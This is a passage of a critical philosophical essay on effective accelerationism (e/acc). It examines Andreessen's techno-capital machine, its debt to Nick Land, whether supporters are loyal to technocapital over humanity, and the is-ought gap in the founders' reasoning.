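Some of this looseness is forgivable. Bayeslord recalled that e/acc grew out of conversations at three or four in the morning, with about twenty listeners at most, and the founders wrote the July notes in a hurry. Most new online groups talk like this, and a critic who examines every phrase may mistake banter for doctrine. The New Atlantis finds that the founders' love of memes can overshadow their substance, but that both support efforts to align AI with human welfare when they are serious.

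The less forgiving view is that irony lets a speaker withdraw a literal claim when someone challenges it and resume it afterwards. For example, a speaker could claim that the universe has a will, call this a joke when a physicist objects, and repeat the claim once the physicist has gone. Bayeslord's account of the launch lends this view some support. The founders published their principles without long defences, which Bayeslord said turned out to "minimize the attack surface area". In computer security, the attack surface is all the points where an intruder might get in. Bayeslord called this unintentional and said that they were busy people. The lack of long defences made the principles harder for critics to attack, but it must also have made them harder for supporters to check.

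This isn't enough to show that a founder was being evasive. For that, the same person would have to drop a claim when challenged and later make it again. Verdon came closest with Fridman, when he retreated to statistics and then returned to gravity, but he wasn't being ironic. With Greer, he insisted on the word "literally" rather than retreating.

Solana called e/acc just a meme, but he didn't write the July notes. If one supporter publishes a manifesto and another laughs off the criticism, both may be sincere, but their movement can still benefit from the evasion.

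It is therefore fairer to judge each speaker by his own words than to attribute all of their statements to e/acc as a whole. Readers can discount many of Beff Jezos's tweets as performance, since Verdon has more or less told them to. But he has asked them to take the physics seriously, and he told Hsu he hopes to set it out in peer-reviewed papers.

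## Andreessen's techno-capital machine as a servant of people

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the best-known account of technocapital, Andreessen (2023) explains the process with textbook economics instead of thermodynamics, and never mentions entropy or the will of the universe. He also claims that the process serves people, which neither founding text does.

In a section of only about three hundred words, Andreessen writes that if you combine technology and markets, you get the techno-capital machine, "the engine of perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance". Swarthy had defined technocapital in nearly the same way but wrote only that its power and abilities were accelerating. Andreessen also says that it produces more and cheaper goods, and later adds that "the measure of abundance is falling prices".

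He describes the machine's motion as an "upward spiral". People specialize in what they do best relative to others and trade for the rest, which lowers prices and leaves buyers with money to spare. If a household spends £400 a month on food and the price falls by a quarter, it has £100 for something else, perhaps music lessons. Entrepreneurs then use people and machines to meet that demand and find cheaper ways to do so, and the cycle repeats. The spiral can continue forever only if human wants have no limit, a claim for which Andreessen cites the economist Milton Friedman. As evidence that the spiral works, he writes that in 2019 the world had more jobs, higher wages and better material living standards than ever before.

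Andreessen claims that the spiral "never ends", yet a few lines later he calls for deliberate acceleration to "ensure the techno-capital upward spiral continues forever". Swarthy's tenets had much the same problem, but Andreessen's is easier to resolve because he later quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that the future is "open, not predetermined". "Never ends" can then mean that the machine has no natural stopping point, although people could still stop it.

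His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode in which he and his business partner answer listeners' questions about the manifesto. They recorded the episode the month the manifesto was published, so it doesn't show whether the progress in AI since then has changed his mind.

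### The credit to Land

Andreessen attributes the term "techno-capital machine" to Land, but none of the three Land pieces discussed earlier contains it. Andreessen may have merged, from memory, "technocapital singularity" and "machine runaway", which appear in the first and second sentences of "Meltdown", or Land may have used the phrase elsewhere.

The words about abundance are apparently Andreessen's own, but his sentence makes it easy to credit Land with them too. Mother Jones (2024) attributed to Land the idea of a "techno-capital machine…of perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance". This makes Land seem like an optimist, which he would firmly deny being, as d'Ancona points out in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

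The journalist Max Read, quoted on the blog Observational Epidemiology (2023), wrote that Andreessen "gets Land exactly backwards", because for Land techno-capital "is our boss". Read is right, since in "Meltdown" Land calls capital "non-instrumental", meaning that it is nobody's tool, and predicts that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* sets the manifesto beside Land's 1993 description of capitalism as "an invasion from the future", which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's view that techno-capital serves people.

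Land wrote that investors, too, benefit from the market "only by conforming to the axiomatic of neutral profit maximization". A venture capitalist who turned down the most profitable companies for humanity's sake would soon have less money to invest than rivals who backed them. On this account, Andreessen is subject to the machine like everyone else, though he profits greatly from it.

Mother Jones argues that the debt to Land matters because Land is "at best, unconcerned with humanity", and that Andreessen "let the veil slip" by acknowledging it. Andreessen's text partly answers this, because he calls the machine "pro-human" and professes belief in humanity "individually and collectively", the opposite of Land's view. His list of patron saints is also weak evidence of doctrine, since it includes Andy Warhol, the socialist Bertrand Russell and the fictional character John Galt. The article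 also reports that Land tweeted "I like e/acc", but he did so in August 2023, two months before the manifesto.

"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" does not explain where Land went wrong. Land and Andreessen describe much the same circuit, but Land concluded that it would eventually dispense with people. Andreessen needs a reason to think that it will keep needing them, or at least keep benefiting them.

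### Helping the process or using it

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord ask readers to "help [the] acceleration" of the adaptive process. Individuals benefit, if at all, only as parts of civilization. They reject as "awfully anthropocentric" the idea that improving human beings is the only moral path, and compare it to the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. They add that humans would never have emerged if every ancestral species had feared the new species that branched off from it. That may be true, but it would not have helped any species that its own descendants replaced.

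Andreessen puts people at both the beginning and the end of the process. He writes that the "ultimate payoff" of abundance can be a much larger human population, of 50 billion or more. He nevertheless names Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his patron saints.

Andreessen's wording is not entirely consistent with the servant reading. He writes of smart people "recruited into the techno-capital machine" and, following the economist Julian Simon, calls people "the ultimate resource". Recruits normally work for the organization that recruits them. This need not be a contradiction, since members of a cooperative also work for an organization that exists for their benefit, although they can usually vote on what it does.

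The two versions differ most clearly on what to do if the process starts to harm people. The table gives the response that follows from each text.

| What happens | July notes | Manifesto |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall below what people need to live on | Resources have moved to where civilization can use them better, so there is no reason to slow down | A free market should have prevented this, so either the market was not free or the machine has stopped serving people |
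| Conscious machines replace humanity | Intelligence has moved to a better substrate, and the process has succeeded | The machine has failed, since it has nobody left to serve |
| Machines without consciousness replace humanity | The prediction that "zombie" intelligences would lose was wrong, and the light of consciousness is out | The machine has failed, for the same reason |

Andreessen's version therefore has the advantage that it can fail by its own standard. He also says he believes in "testing ideas empirically", so he should welcome such a test.

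Two of Andreessen's other beliefs make it hard to test whether the techno-capital machine serves people. He believes more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology created, so every harm becomes a reason to develop technology faster. He also believes markets prevent monopolies and cartels, so if a monopoly did the damage, he could answer that the market had not been free enough.

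To make his claim that the techno-capital machine serves people testable, Andreessen would have to name in advance a result that would count against it, such as a decade of falling life expectancy in rich countries with lightly regulated technology. Falling prices are not a good enough measure, because prices can also fall in a depression. American prices fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, while unemployment rose to about a quarter of the workforce. Andreessen means prices that fall because production has improved, but a price index alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

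### Three senses of "serves"

Andreessen writes that the machine "serves us" and "works for us". This could mean that somebody made the machine in order to benefit people, or that it usually benefits them, whether or not anyone designed it to. It could also mean that the machine does what people tell it to. A machine can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. For example, a slot machine responds every time the player presses the button, but on average the player loses money.

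Andreessen doesn't argue that anyone designed the techno-capital machine, and much of what he writes about markets counts against the idea. He says markets don't require people to be "perfect, or even well intentioned", and quotes Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. He thinks central planning is doomed to fail because the economy is too complex. Engineers design particular machines, often to help people, but by his account nobody designed the techno-capital machine as a whole.

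Andreessen does argue that the techno-capital machine tends to serve people, and he has real evidence for this. Apart from the long rise in living standards, his main evidence is the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations. If a new process saves £100, the inventor keeps about £2 and everyone else gets £98, largely through lower prices. Andreessen rounds this ratio to 50 to 1 and concludes that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic".

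The conclusion is too strong, because the figure describes how people divide a gain and doesn't show that there always is one. Suppose a product is worth £2 to its maker and £98 to its buyers, but does £150 of damage to people who neither make nor buy it. Society is £50 worse off, even though buyers still get 98% of the gain from the product. Leaded petrol was arguably an example, since drivers got smoother engines while children breathed the lead.

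Andreessen claims that in a properly free market, comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Ricardo's principle is that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others, but it doesn't guarantee any particular wage. Suppose a machine translates 100 pages an hour and rents for £5 an hour, so that each page costs 5p. A translator who manages two pages an hour can then charge no more than 10p an hour. Changing jobs won't help her much if machines are as cheap at everything else she could do.

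High wages for work that machines can also do therefore depend on machine time staying expensive, but Andreessen hopes to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". He also expects physical goods to cost no more than pencils, so ten pence might buy plenty of anything that machines can make. It would still not cover much of the rent on a flat in London, where land is scarce.

People could still do well if they owned some of the machines or received part of the income from them. Andreessen sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system for the vulnerable. But he rejects a universal basic income, which he says would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". If most people's labour were worth 10p an hour, it is hard to see how his welfare system would differ from a basic income.

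Andreessen mostly assumes that the machine serves people in the sense of obeying them. He declares that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", and supports this only with a remark about victim mentality. Gary Marcus complains in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that the manifesto's statement of beliefs is "declaration". His complaint is unfair to the economic passages, which contain arguments, but it fits this passage well.

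Andreessen's section on markets offers a better argument. He writes that a seller who finds no buyers either learns and changes or leaves the market. Customers therefore give the machine instructions every time they spend money, and it usually follows them. But customers with more money have more influence. If ninety-nine patients have £1 each for a cure and one has £1,000 for a hair treatment, the hair treatment attracts about ten times as much money. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* similarly complains that leaving decisions about technology to markets "favors venture capitalists like him over others". Andreessen answers that falling prices help everyone who buys anything, "which is to say everyone". This is a good answer about who benefits, but it doesn't address who directs the machine.

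Shoppers also can't slow down the machine as a whole. They can refuse to buy a particular product, but anything larger requires laws and public institutions. Andreessen treats most such efforts as hostile. He lists "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a "demoralization campaign", and writes that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, calling the preventable deaths "a form of murder". His claim that the machine serves people is much weaker if it is always wrong for them to slow it down.

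Andreessen comes close to conceding this himself. Critics say that machines take choices away by making decisions for us, and he replies that this is "undoubtedly true", but that the freedom that comes with abundance more than makes up for it. Whether it does is again a question about tendency, so the claim that the machine serves people depends almost entirely on how long its benefits last.

### Worship and dignity

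In *Effective obfuscation* (Citation Needed, 2023), Molly White says that Andreessen "worshipped" the machine as a force destined to produce an upward spiral unless people concerned with ethics, safety or sustainability constrain it. The manifesto's style supports her. Andreessen brings "the good news", venerates patron saints, and repeats "We believe" more than a hundred times. The content supports her less, because he values the machine for what it gives people, not for its own sake. He also writes that material abundance "opens the space for religion", which suggests that he doesn't see the manifesto as a religion itself.

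White's stronger argument is about self-interest. She finds it telling that Silicon Valley's philosophies "all happen to align with their adherents becoming disgustingly wealthy", and asks where to find the billionaires whose new philosophy convinced them that their wealth was indefensible. Andreessen would presumably cite Smith and Nordhaus to answer that motives don't matter if the public gets 98 per cent of the value. He could be right, but his self-interest is a reason to check his figures, and he offers his list of patron saints "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations".

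Mike Brock, a former technology executive, goes further in Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025). He accuses e/acc of "subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative framed as inevitable", and argues that this makes technology an end in itself and debate about it pointless. Some of this criticism does not apply to Andreessen. The "cosmic entropy maximization" that Brock objects to comes from Verdon's side of the movement, and the three sentences he quotes as the manifesto's central claims do not appear in the text on Andreessen Horowitz's site. Brock also calls the manifesto fascist, although Andreessen writes in it that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace". But Andreessen also paraphrases the Futurist manifesto of Filippo Marinetti, who later co-wrote the Fascist one, and lists Marinetti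 as a patron saint, which lends Brock's charge some support.

Brock doesn't discuss Andreessen's view of dignity. In the passage against basic income, Andreessen writes that "man was meant to be useful, to be productive, to be proud". Many people who have lost a job would agree. But this view makes his position more vulnerable to Brock's charge, because if dignity depends on being useful, a machine that does everything better than people could take away their dignity while making them rich.

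Brock wants technology to remain subject to democratic accountability and "meaningful consent". Andreessen can claim that markets already provide consent, since he says both sides benefit from an exchange "or it doesn't happen". But a family living with the noise of a data centre next door has no part in the exchange between the company that built it and its customers, and never agreed to the noise.

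## Serving, riding and having faith: technocapital as an object of loyalty

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) introduced e/acc to general readers with Andreessen's line that the techno-capital machine "works for us". Beff Jezos described the reverse in a tweet that Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reproduces. He wrote that others claimed to be building a god in the human image, but "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." People build a conduit for the sake of what will flow through it, so someone who thinks of his work that way might keep supporting technocapital after it had stopped doing people any good.

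Many supporters would presumably stop well before then. Their slogans rarely make this clear, but the verbs they use to describe their own role in the process give some clues.

### The verbs

The verbs imply four relations to technocapital. A servant works toward its ends, whatever they are. A rider uses it to reach a goal he already had. A steward looks after it for somebody's benefit, and a believer trusts it to turn out well.

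| Wording | Speaker and date | Where it occurs | Relation implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "usher in and control the hyper-parameters" | Swarthy, May 2022 | May post, tenet 8 | Steward |
| "maximize the probability" | Swarthy, May 2022 | May post, tenet 10 | Servant |
| "Help unleash the beast" | Beff Jezos, June 2022 | Tweet | Servant |
| "help its acceleration" | Beff Jezos and bayeslord, July 2022 | July notes | Servant |
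| "follow the 'will of the universe'" | The same | July notes | Servant |
| "leaning into the thermodynamic bias" | The same | July notes | Rider |
| "having faith" | The same | July notes | Believer |
| "climbing the Kardashev gradient" | Verdon, by late 2023 | Truthdig | Unclear |
| "building the conduit" | Beff Jezos, by December 2024 | Reason | Servant |
| "worshipped" | Molly White, a critic, 2023 | Citation Needed | Believer |
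| "subordinating human dignity" | Mike Brock, a critic, 2025 | Techdirt | Servant |

The word "serve" appears only once in the founding texts, where Beff Jezos and bayeslord wrote that matter rearranges itself to "serve towards" its own preservation. Andreessen later applied the word to the machine. Neither founding text, in the copies that survive, asks people to serve technocapital, so readers have to infer that relation from the words "help" and "follow".

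The words "ride", "steer" and "steward" do not appear in the July notes or in the eight surviving tenets of the May post. Bayeslord wrote of a train with passengers but didn't say that they should enjoy the ride. The critic Benjamin Noys, who popularised the term accelerationism in 2010, described the older accelerationists as trying to ride the forces of capitalist production and turn them against capitalism. Swarthy came closest to the idea of steering when he wrote about controlling hyperparameters, but "steward" is only a convenient label for that. "Worshipped" and "subordinating" are critics' words, and White applied hers to Andreessen, who thinks the machine works for him.

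The founders used different verbs to describe how people relate to technocapital. Swarthy mostly wrote about what people can control and affect, whereas Beff Jezos preferred to write about helping, following and building conduits. They may never have agreed on what the relationship should be, and may not have noticed that they disagreed.

### A test for loyalty

Loyalty here means support that would continue even if technocapital stopped serving the supporter's other values. A shareholder in a football club and a fan may both attend every match while the club makes money, so attendance alone doesn't show which of them is loyal. If the club drops two divisions and stops paying dividends, the shareholder sells, but the fan buys a ticket for next season.

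Supporters of technocapital believe it is still delivering what they want. They expect the same process to bring more wealth, energy and intelligence, so their enthusiasm doesn't show which of these they would give up for the others. To find out, we have to look at what they say about cases where the process conflicts with their other values.

Some earlier accelerationists made their support conditional. Xenogothic quotes the cultural theorist Mark Fisher, who wrote that accelerationism "does not mean accelerating any or everything in capitalism willy-nilly". Fisher wanted to accelerate only the processes that capitalism starts and then obstructs, such as the growth of desires that it cannot satisfy. He would have had no reason to support a new technology that merely made firms more profitable.

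According to Mother Jones, accelerationists want every dollar of tech money to go back into tech companies, and Beff Jezos has called giving money to charity "a waste". These views alone don't show loyalty to growth, because a person could agree with Jezos and still care about the poor. An investment of £1,000 growing at 7 per cent a year becomes about £29,500 after fifty years, and a patient donor could then help many more people than he can today. But if every return must go back into another company forever, there is never anything to spend, and a person who followed that rule would be loyal to growth much as a fan is loyal to a club.

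The quotation in Mother Jones doesn't show which of these Beff Jezos had in mind. He may simply have thought that companies help people more than charities do, as many economists believe they did in poor countries that have grown rich.

### Faith, will and allegiance

Beff Jezos and bayeslord came closest to professing loyalty in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, where they wrote that e/acc is about "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". Faith can mean trust or fidelity, and only fidelity is loyalty in the sense just defined. A patient who has faith in a surgeon expects the operation to go well, and will look for another surgeon if that surgeon's operations keep going badly. A woman who keeps faith with a husband in prison isn't predicting anything.

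The founders mostly seem to use "faith" to mean trust. Shortly before the line about faith, they argue that an adaptive system will eventually outperform a static one, and later they tell readers not to worry about intelligences without consciousness. These are predictions, which people can give up if they fail. But the founders promise better performance only on "sufficiently long timescales", and they name no result that would shake their faith. People whose trust no failure can end will act just as if they had sworn loyalty.

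The founders next wrote that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", which they explained as "leaning into" a thermodynamic bias towards greater and smarter civilizations. Leaning into a bias requires no loyalty. A gambler who knows that a die lands on six half the time will bet on six, and will switch to four if somebody swaps the die for one that favors four. If the founders had stopped there, e/acc would be a way of betting on the likely winner.

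Following a will is different, because a follower goes where someone else decides. A reader's comment under the notes illustrates this with a story about a doctor who could treat a middle-aged woman's cancer but declines, on the grounds that the universe wills her to die and return her nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus to younger living things. He spends the appointment explaining how soil bacteria will process her remains. He is right about the bacteria, but he is also loyal to the nutrient cycle, because he sides with it when it conflicts with his patient's interests.

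The story is a little unfair to the founders, who wanted smarter civilizations and would surely count a cure for cancer as progress. But they didn't indicate what a supporter should do when the universe's supposed direction conflicts with a person's life, and the doctor shows what "follow" would mean if they intended it strictly.

The only word in the notes that literally names a loyalty is "allegiance", which the founders used when they wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is the material in which a process runs, such as nerve cells for a human mind or silicon chips for a computer program. Someone can have no allegiance to a substrate and still care about human beings, and substrate neutrality does not by itself commit anyone to technocapital.

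The founders contrasted their neutrality with transhumanism, the movement for using technology to improve human bodies and minds. Truthdig objects that most transhumanists have no allegiance to biology either. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, a longtermist, who writes that keeping humanity forever as it is now "may also squander our legacy". It adds that many longtermists look forward to digital people living in computer simulations. The objection is sound, but Ord's wording is about what humanity might become, whereas the founders wrote about where consciousness might go.

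The founders said that the light of consciousness would "have to be transduced" to non-biological substrates in order to spread to the stars. To transduce something is to convert it from one form to another, as a microphone turns sound into an electric current. If a machine took over a particular person's memories and character, that person might arguably survive, and some transhumanists hope for this. But consciousness in general could also pass from humans to machines without any individual being transferred. The founders didn't specify which they meant, though Beff Jezos called himself a post-humanist.

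### A future of conscious machines without humans

Suppose that the next stage of growth leaves no humans, only conscious machines that live well, and that none of them contains a copy of a human mind. A supporter who calls this outcome acceptable might only mean that it is better than a dead planet. To test for loyalty, we need to offer a choice between an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year if machines replace people and one that grows by 2 per cent if people survive alongside the machines.

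At 3 per cent annual growth, the economy is about 7,100 times larger after 300 years. At 2 per cent, it takes about 448 years to reach that size, so keeping the humans delays it by roughly 150 years.

A servant chooses the faster future because his job is to help the acceleration, not to look after the human population. A rider prefers the slower one, since a vehicle that arrives without him is no use to him. If he can't have the slower future, he tries to get off, though this may be impossible on bayeslord's train.

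A steward's answer depends on whose benefit he has in mind. If he acts for humanity, he readily chooses the slower future. If he acts for consciousness, as swarthy's first tenet suggests, he will probably choose it too. Longtermists, according to Truthdig, expect the universe to stay habitable for trillions of years, and on that scale a delay of 150 years hardly matters. A steward acting for consciousness would accept machines without humans only if the alternative were no consciousness at all.

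The believer has the most trouble with the question. He expects the process to lead to a future with room for everyone, so he sees no need to choose. If it leads instead to a future with machines and no humans, he must either give up his faith or decide that this was the good outcome all along.

The founders never wrote that they would prefer the faster future, but the policy in the July notes leads to it. They wanted to let the system "dynamically adapt by itself" and objected to most attempts at top-down control. If competition moved towards the world without people, they would have ruled out the obvious means of stopping it. They would then reach the same result as someone who serves technocapital, even if they had hoped for a different one.

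In the comments on *on the debate between jezos and leahy*, one reader wrote that the word for "entities that are most inclined towards growth" is cancer, which tends to kill its host. The comparison fits a process that dies after destroying what it lives on. In the test case, though, the machines keep growing without their host, so anyone who values only growth has nothing to regret.

### The dispute over Verdon

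Verdon's remarks about extinction are easier to reconcile than the argument about them suggests. Truthdig reports his estimate that AGI has almost no chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and quotes his statement that e/acc aims to "minimize existential risk to life itself, as a whole". He contrasted this aim with the human-centred concern of longtermists. He and a colleague also called the loss of consciousness in the universe "the absolute worst outcome".

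Verdon's estimate of the risk is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If conscious machines had a 20 per cent chance of replacing humanity and nothing would extinguish consciousness altogether, the risk to life as a whole would be zero, while the risk to humans would be one in five. Someone could sincerely give his estimate and still think humans had a fair chance of dying out, though Verdon himself may not believe this.

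Some of his other remarks are much friendlier to people. The same article reports that he and his colleagues want humanity to spread beyond the Earth and to "increase human flourishing via pro-population growth policies". He said he was keen to fund work on augmenting people and combining them with machines. In a 2023 interview, he said that e/acc and effective altruism both care about "civilization and the benefit of all", and he has called e/acc an "emergent altruism" that works from the bottom up. If he means these statements, he would prefer the slower future in the test case, or at least see its appeal.

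Yudkowsky saw none of this in Beff Jezos. *unpicking extinction*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a tweet in which Yudkowsky predicted that the superintelligence that wipes out humanity would consume the surrounding galaxies and would not want other happy beings to exist. He then imagined Beff Jezos replying that he didn't care enough about the prediction to dispute it: "I'm happy so long as entropy increases faster than it otherwise would." Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought Beff Jezos supported actions that would probably kill everyone and considered that result good.

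A commenter in the same discussion answered that this "isn't what Beff believes at all". He compared entropy in e/acc to money in Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy, where a fortune is not good in itself but is "a strong signal that you are on the right track". On this view, entropy indicates progress, and there is no reason to increase it for its own sake. A supporter who saw it this way would stop caring about entropy once it no longer tracked anything he valued.

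The comparison fits Verdon's concern for consciousness better than Yudkowsky's caricature does. But the commenter also said that Objectivists can usually assume anyone who appeals to the benefit of all mankind is a villain, and that e/acc supporters can assume the same of anyone who promotes deceleration. Someone who dismisses every warning because of who gave it will be slow to learn that his indicator has failed. Loyalty to his own side would cause this even if he felt no loyalty to entropy.

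Other defenders quoted the July notes against Mowshowitz, especially the assurance that "zombie" intelligences would be at a disadvantage to conscious ones. This is good evidence against Yudkowsky's version, because someone who cared only about entropy would have no reason to mention zombies. It is much weaker evidence against Mowshowitz's version, because Beff Jezos could care deeply about consciousness and still be content for machines to carry it on after the last human had died.

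Defenders also argue that human extinction would be a colossal economic loss, so anyone who trusts markets to avoid losses will not expect acceleration to cause it. On this view, Verdon accepts replacement only in the sense that he would rather have conscious machines survive an asteroid than have nothing survive it. The market argument is decent as long as people own the firms and buy the goods. But if machines came to own firms and trade with one another, human extinction would be, in economic terms, only the loss of some customers.

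Mowshowitz reported that he and Yudkowsky thought they agreed with Beff Jezos about what would happen and differed only over whether it was good. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence with no interest in happy beings, whereas the July notes predict that consciousness will win. Truthdig points out that Nick Bostrom, a leading longtermist, would count the replacement of people by machines that lack consciousness as an existential catastrophe. Verdon should agree, given his own description of the worst outcome. If he were convinced that the machines would lack consciousness, his values would give him a strong reason to slow down, and only loyalty to the process would keep him from doing so.

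The evidence supports Mowshowitz more than Yudkowsky, but it does not support everything Mowshowitz claimed. Verdon has written several times that consciousness matters whether or not it is biological. He apparently does not consider the end of humanity the worst outcome, provided that conscious machines remain. No passage that either side quotes shows that he wants people to die out, or that he would prefer a world without them to one that kept them but progressed slightly more slowly.

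### What ordinary supporters believe

Most people who put "e/acc" in their profiles probably don't accept what Verdon accepts. Mowshowitz's survey figure of perhaps 15 per cent is useful mainly because he opposes the movement and had no motive to make it look moderate.

The survey result is too rough to support a strong conclusion. Mowshowitz's sentence includes neither the question nor the number of respondents. A result of 15 per cent would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way in a random sample of 100, and about two in a sample of 1,000. But people who answer a survey on social media are not a random sample. Those who enjoy shocking outsiders may be keener to respond, and some will choose the most alarming answer as a joke.

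The wording matters even more, because a yes to "Would you accept human extinction if conscious machines survived?" could mean that the respondent prefers this future, could bear it, or would choose it over total destruction. Many effective altruists might say yes in the last sense. A survey would have to offer something like the choice between 3 and 2 per cent growth to measure how many supporters are loyal to the process.

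Judging by accounts of why people joined e/acc, strong loyalty to technocapital seems rare. Xenogothic quotes a tweet in which Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, described e/acc as technological optimism that aims for as much abundance for humans as possible. A process that left no humans would not fit that description, so Tan's support, as he states it, is conditional.

The New Atlantis finds that e/acc became popular with many technologists who don't work on AI at all. They feared that public suspicion of the whole tech industry would "extinguish the light of tech itself", and saw e/acc as a counterweight. The phrase borrows the founders' image of light but makes tech the thing to protect. A software engineer tired of hostile headlines can therefore join without having an opinion on whether silicon can be conscious.

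For some people, the label may have meant even less. Santiago Cortés compares the way prominent people in tech move through ideologies, such as from effective altruism to e/acc, to the turnover of fast fashion. The comparison is satirical and doesn't measure how often people switch, but anyone who changes philosophies that quickly isn't loyal to a process that takes centuries.

In *Accelerate or Die!*, Lonsdale presents e/acc as compatible with religion and other ethical frameworks, and hopes it will inspire a cultural and technological renaissance in the West. It can only be compatible with them if the support it requires is conditional. A Christian who believes that God made human beings in his image can welcome better medicine and cheaper energy, but presumably not a future in which machines replace human beings. If supporting e/acc meant supporting that future too, it would conflict with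 her religion, but Lonsdale doesn't ask his listeners to choose between the two.

Mother Jones reports that fans of e/acc regard faster profit-driven innovation as "a moral good—and an inevitability". Someone can hold both beliefs without being loyal to technocapital. A doctor may think that vaccination is good and bound to spread, but she would still want it stopped if the vaccine turned out to be harmful.

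Some people outside e/acc would also welcome successors to humanity. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* summarises an October 2025 essay about them. In it Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher speaking for himself, describes a feeling that anyone who favours people over AI has caught a "mind virus", and that humans should "get out of the way". The founders of e/acc, whom Lanier was not discussing, had used both phrases in 2022. Lanier thought few people hold the belief, but "they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". If he is right, which supporters share the belief matters more than what proportion do.

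### From service to survival

By 2025 critics associated the movement with the slogan "accelerate or die". Brock, in Techdirt, presents it as the false choice that e/acc offers humanity. It is also the title of Lonsdale's episode and of a chapter in Verdon's 2026 interview with Hsu.

"Accelerate or die" gives the listener's own survival as the reason to accelerate, although Brock takes the slogan as part of an attempt to subordinate people to technology. Anyone who accepts that reason should stop once accelerating becomes more likely to kill them than not accelerating. The slogan therefore suits a frightened rider of technocapital rather than a servant, who would not need the threat of death.

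Verdon kept the grander account. The chapter of the Hsu interview on the physics of e/acc lasts nearly 23 minutes, longer than the one on accelerating or dying. But his objections to pausing AI development, which concerned enforcement and world government, were mostly practical and political, so a listener could share them without any faith in the adaptive process.

He came nearest to naming something he values more than growth when he preferred death or Mars to a world government. If he also refused a world government that made the economy grow faster, that would be evidence against his loyalty to technocapital. But the one he imagined brings stagnation, so his example doesn't make him choose between freedom and growth.

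## The step from describing technocapital to endorsing it

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes ten points about matter, minds and markets before it first states what e/acc wants. Beff Jezos and bayeslord then write that one goal is "to not only acknowledge" the adaptive principle behind all this, "but also help its acceleration". Acknowledging a principle means accepting that a description is true, which many people do without choosing to help it along. An epidemiologist, for example, can acknowledge that flu spreads faster in winter and still work to slow its spread.

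The word "should" appears three times in the notes, once in a report of what opponents want. The other two times, the founders use it to say how to reach a goal. Hierarchies should keep adapting "in order to be optimal" at capturing what is useful to civilization, and people should seek energy beyond the solar system to maintain the "very special state of matter" that is life and intelligence. Calling this state of matter "special" is about as close as the founders come to giving a reason for either goal.

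In the March 2023 conversation transcribed on diyhpl.us, one speaker asked why the forces of life, competition and capitalism are "a net emergent good". The reply was about working hard and contributing to the techno-capital machine instead of destroying it. That would make sense if the machine were good, but the reply doesn't show that it is.

The founders offered their physics as an explanation of why e/acc is "so fundamentally important", so they must have thought that it supported the movement's goal. They didn't need such support, since a movement can announce a goal without proving it.

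The notes close with the heading "in a nutshell". The list that originally followed it might have made the connection clearer, but it is missing from text copies. One commenter on the notes summarized their message as "stop fighting the will of the universe and embrace it". Neither "fighting" nor "embrace" appears in the text above the heading, so the commenter may have been repeating the list. The comment doesn't show whether the list also gave swarthy's reason, that nobody can stop the process.

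### Hume, Moore and Huxley

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be the case without explaining the change. His point, now called the is-ought gap, is that no statement of what people should do follows from statements of fact alone. Suppose an engineer finds that a bridge will collapse under a heavy lorry. Lorry drivers should stay off it only because they want to avoid a collapse, and a demolition crew that wants the bridge down might respond to the same finding by parking a lorry on it.

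Beff Jezos went from describing technocapital to endorsing it in a single sentence when he called giving to charity a waste. His reason, quoted in Mother Jones, was that a charity is "not a self-sustaining/growing organism like a corporation". That may be true of most charities, but it makes them a waste only if money should always go to things that grow by themselves, a rule that would also exclude paying for a funeral.

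One Twitter thread defending e/acc claimed to close the gap by defining what ought to happen as what will probably happen. On that definition, a loaded die ought to land on six and a very drunk driver ought to crash. The thread's writer admitted to confusing the two meanings on purpose, then offered a more serious argument. It held that cultures compete and that values survive if they help the people who hold them multiply, so in the long run people's values will converge on growth. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids its members to have children, had several thousand members in the 1840s and have almost none now. Their decline supports the claim about which values spread, but it doesn't show that the Shakers were wrong about how to live.

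People often confuse Hume's point with a related argument in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore objected to defining goodness as a natural property, such as being pleasant or more evolved. As *The Beginning and the End* (2013) points out, he did not claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". If "good" meant "captures more free energy", asking whether something that captures more free energy is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But anyone can sensibly ask that question about a bank of electric heaters in an empty desert, and most people would answer no.

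Moore's argument has a well-known weakness. Before chemists worked out water's composition, people could sensibly ask whether it was H₂O, and the answer was still yes. A supporter of e/acc could say that goodness has likewise turned out to be growth. Chemists could burn hydrogen in oxygen and collect the water, but the founders don't suggest any observation that would show goodness is growth.

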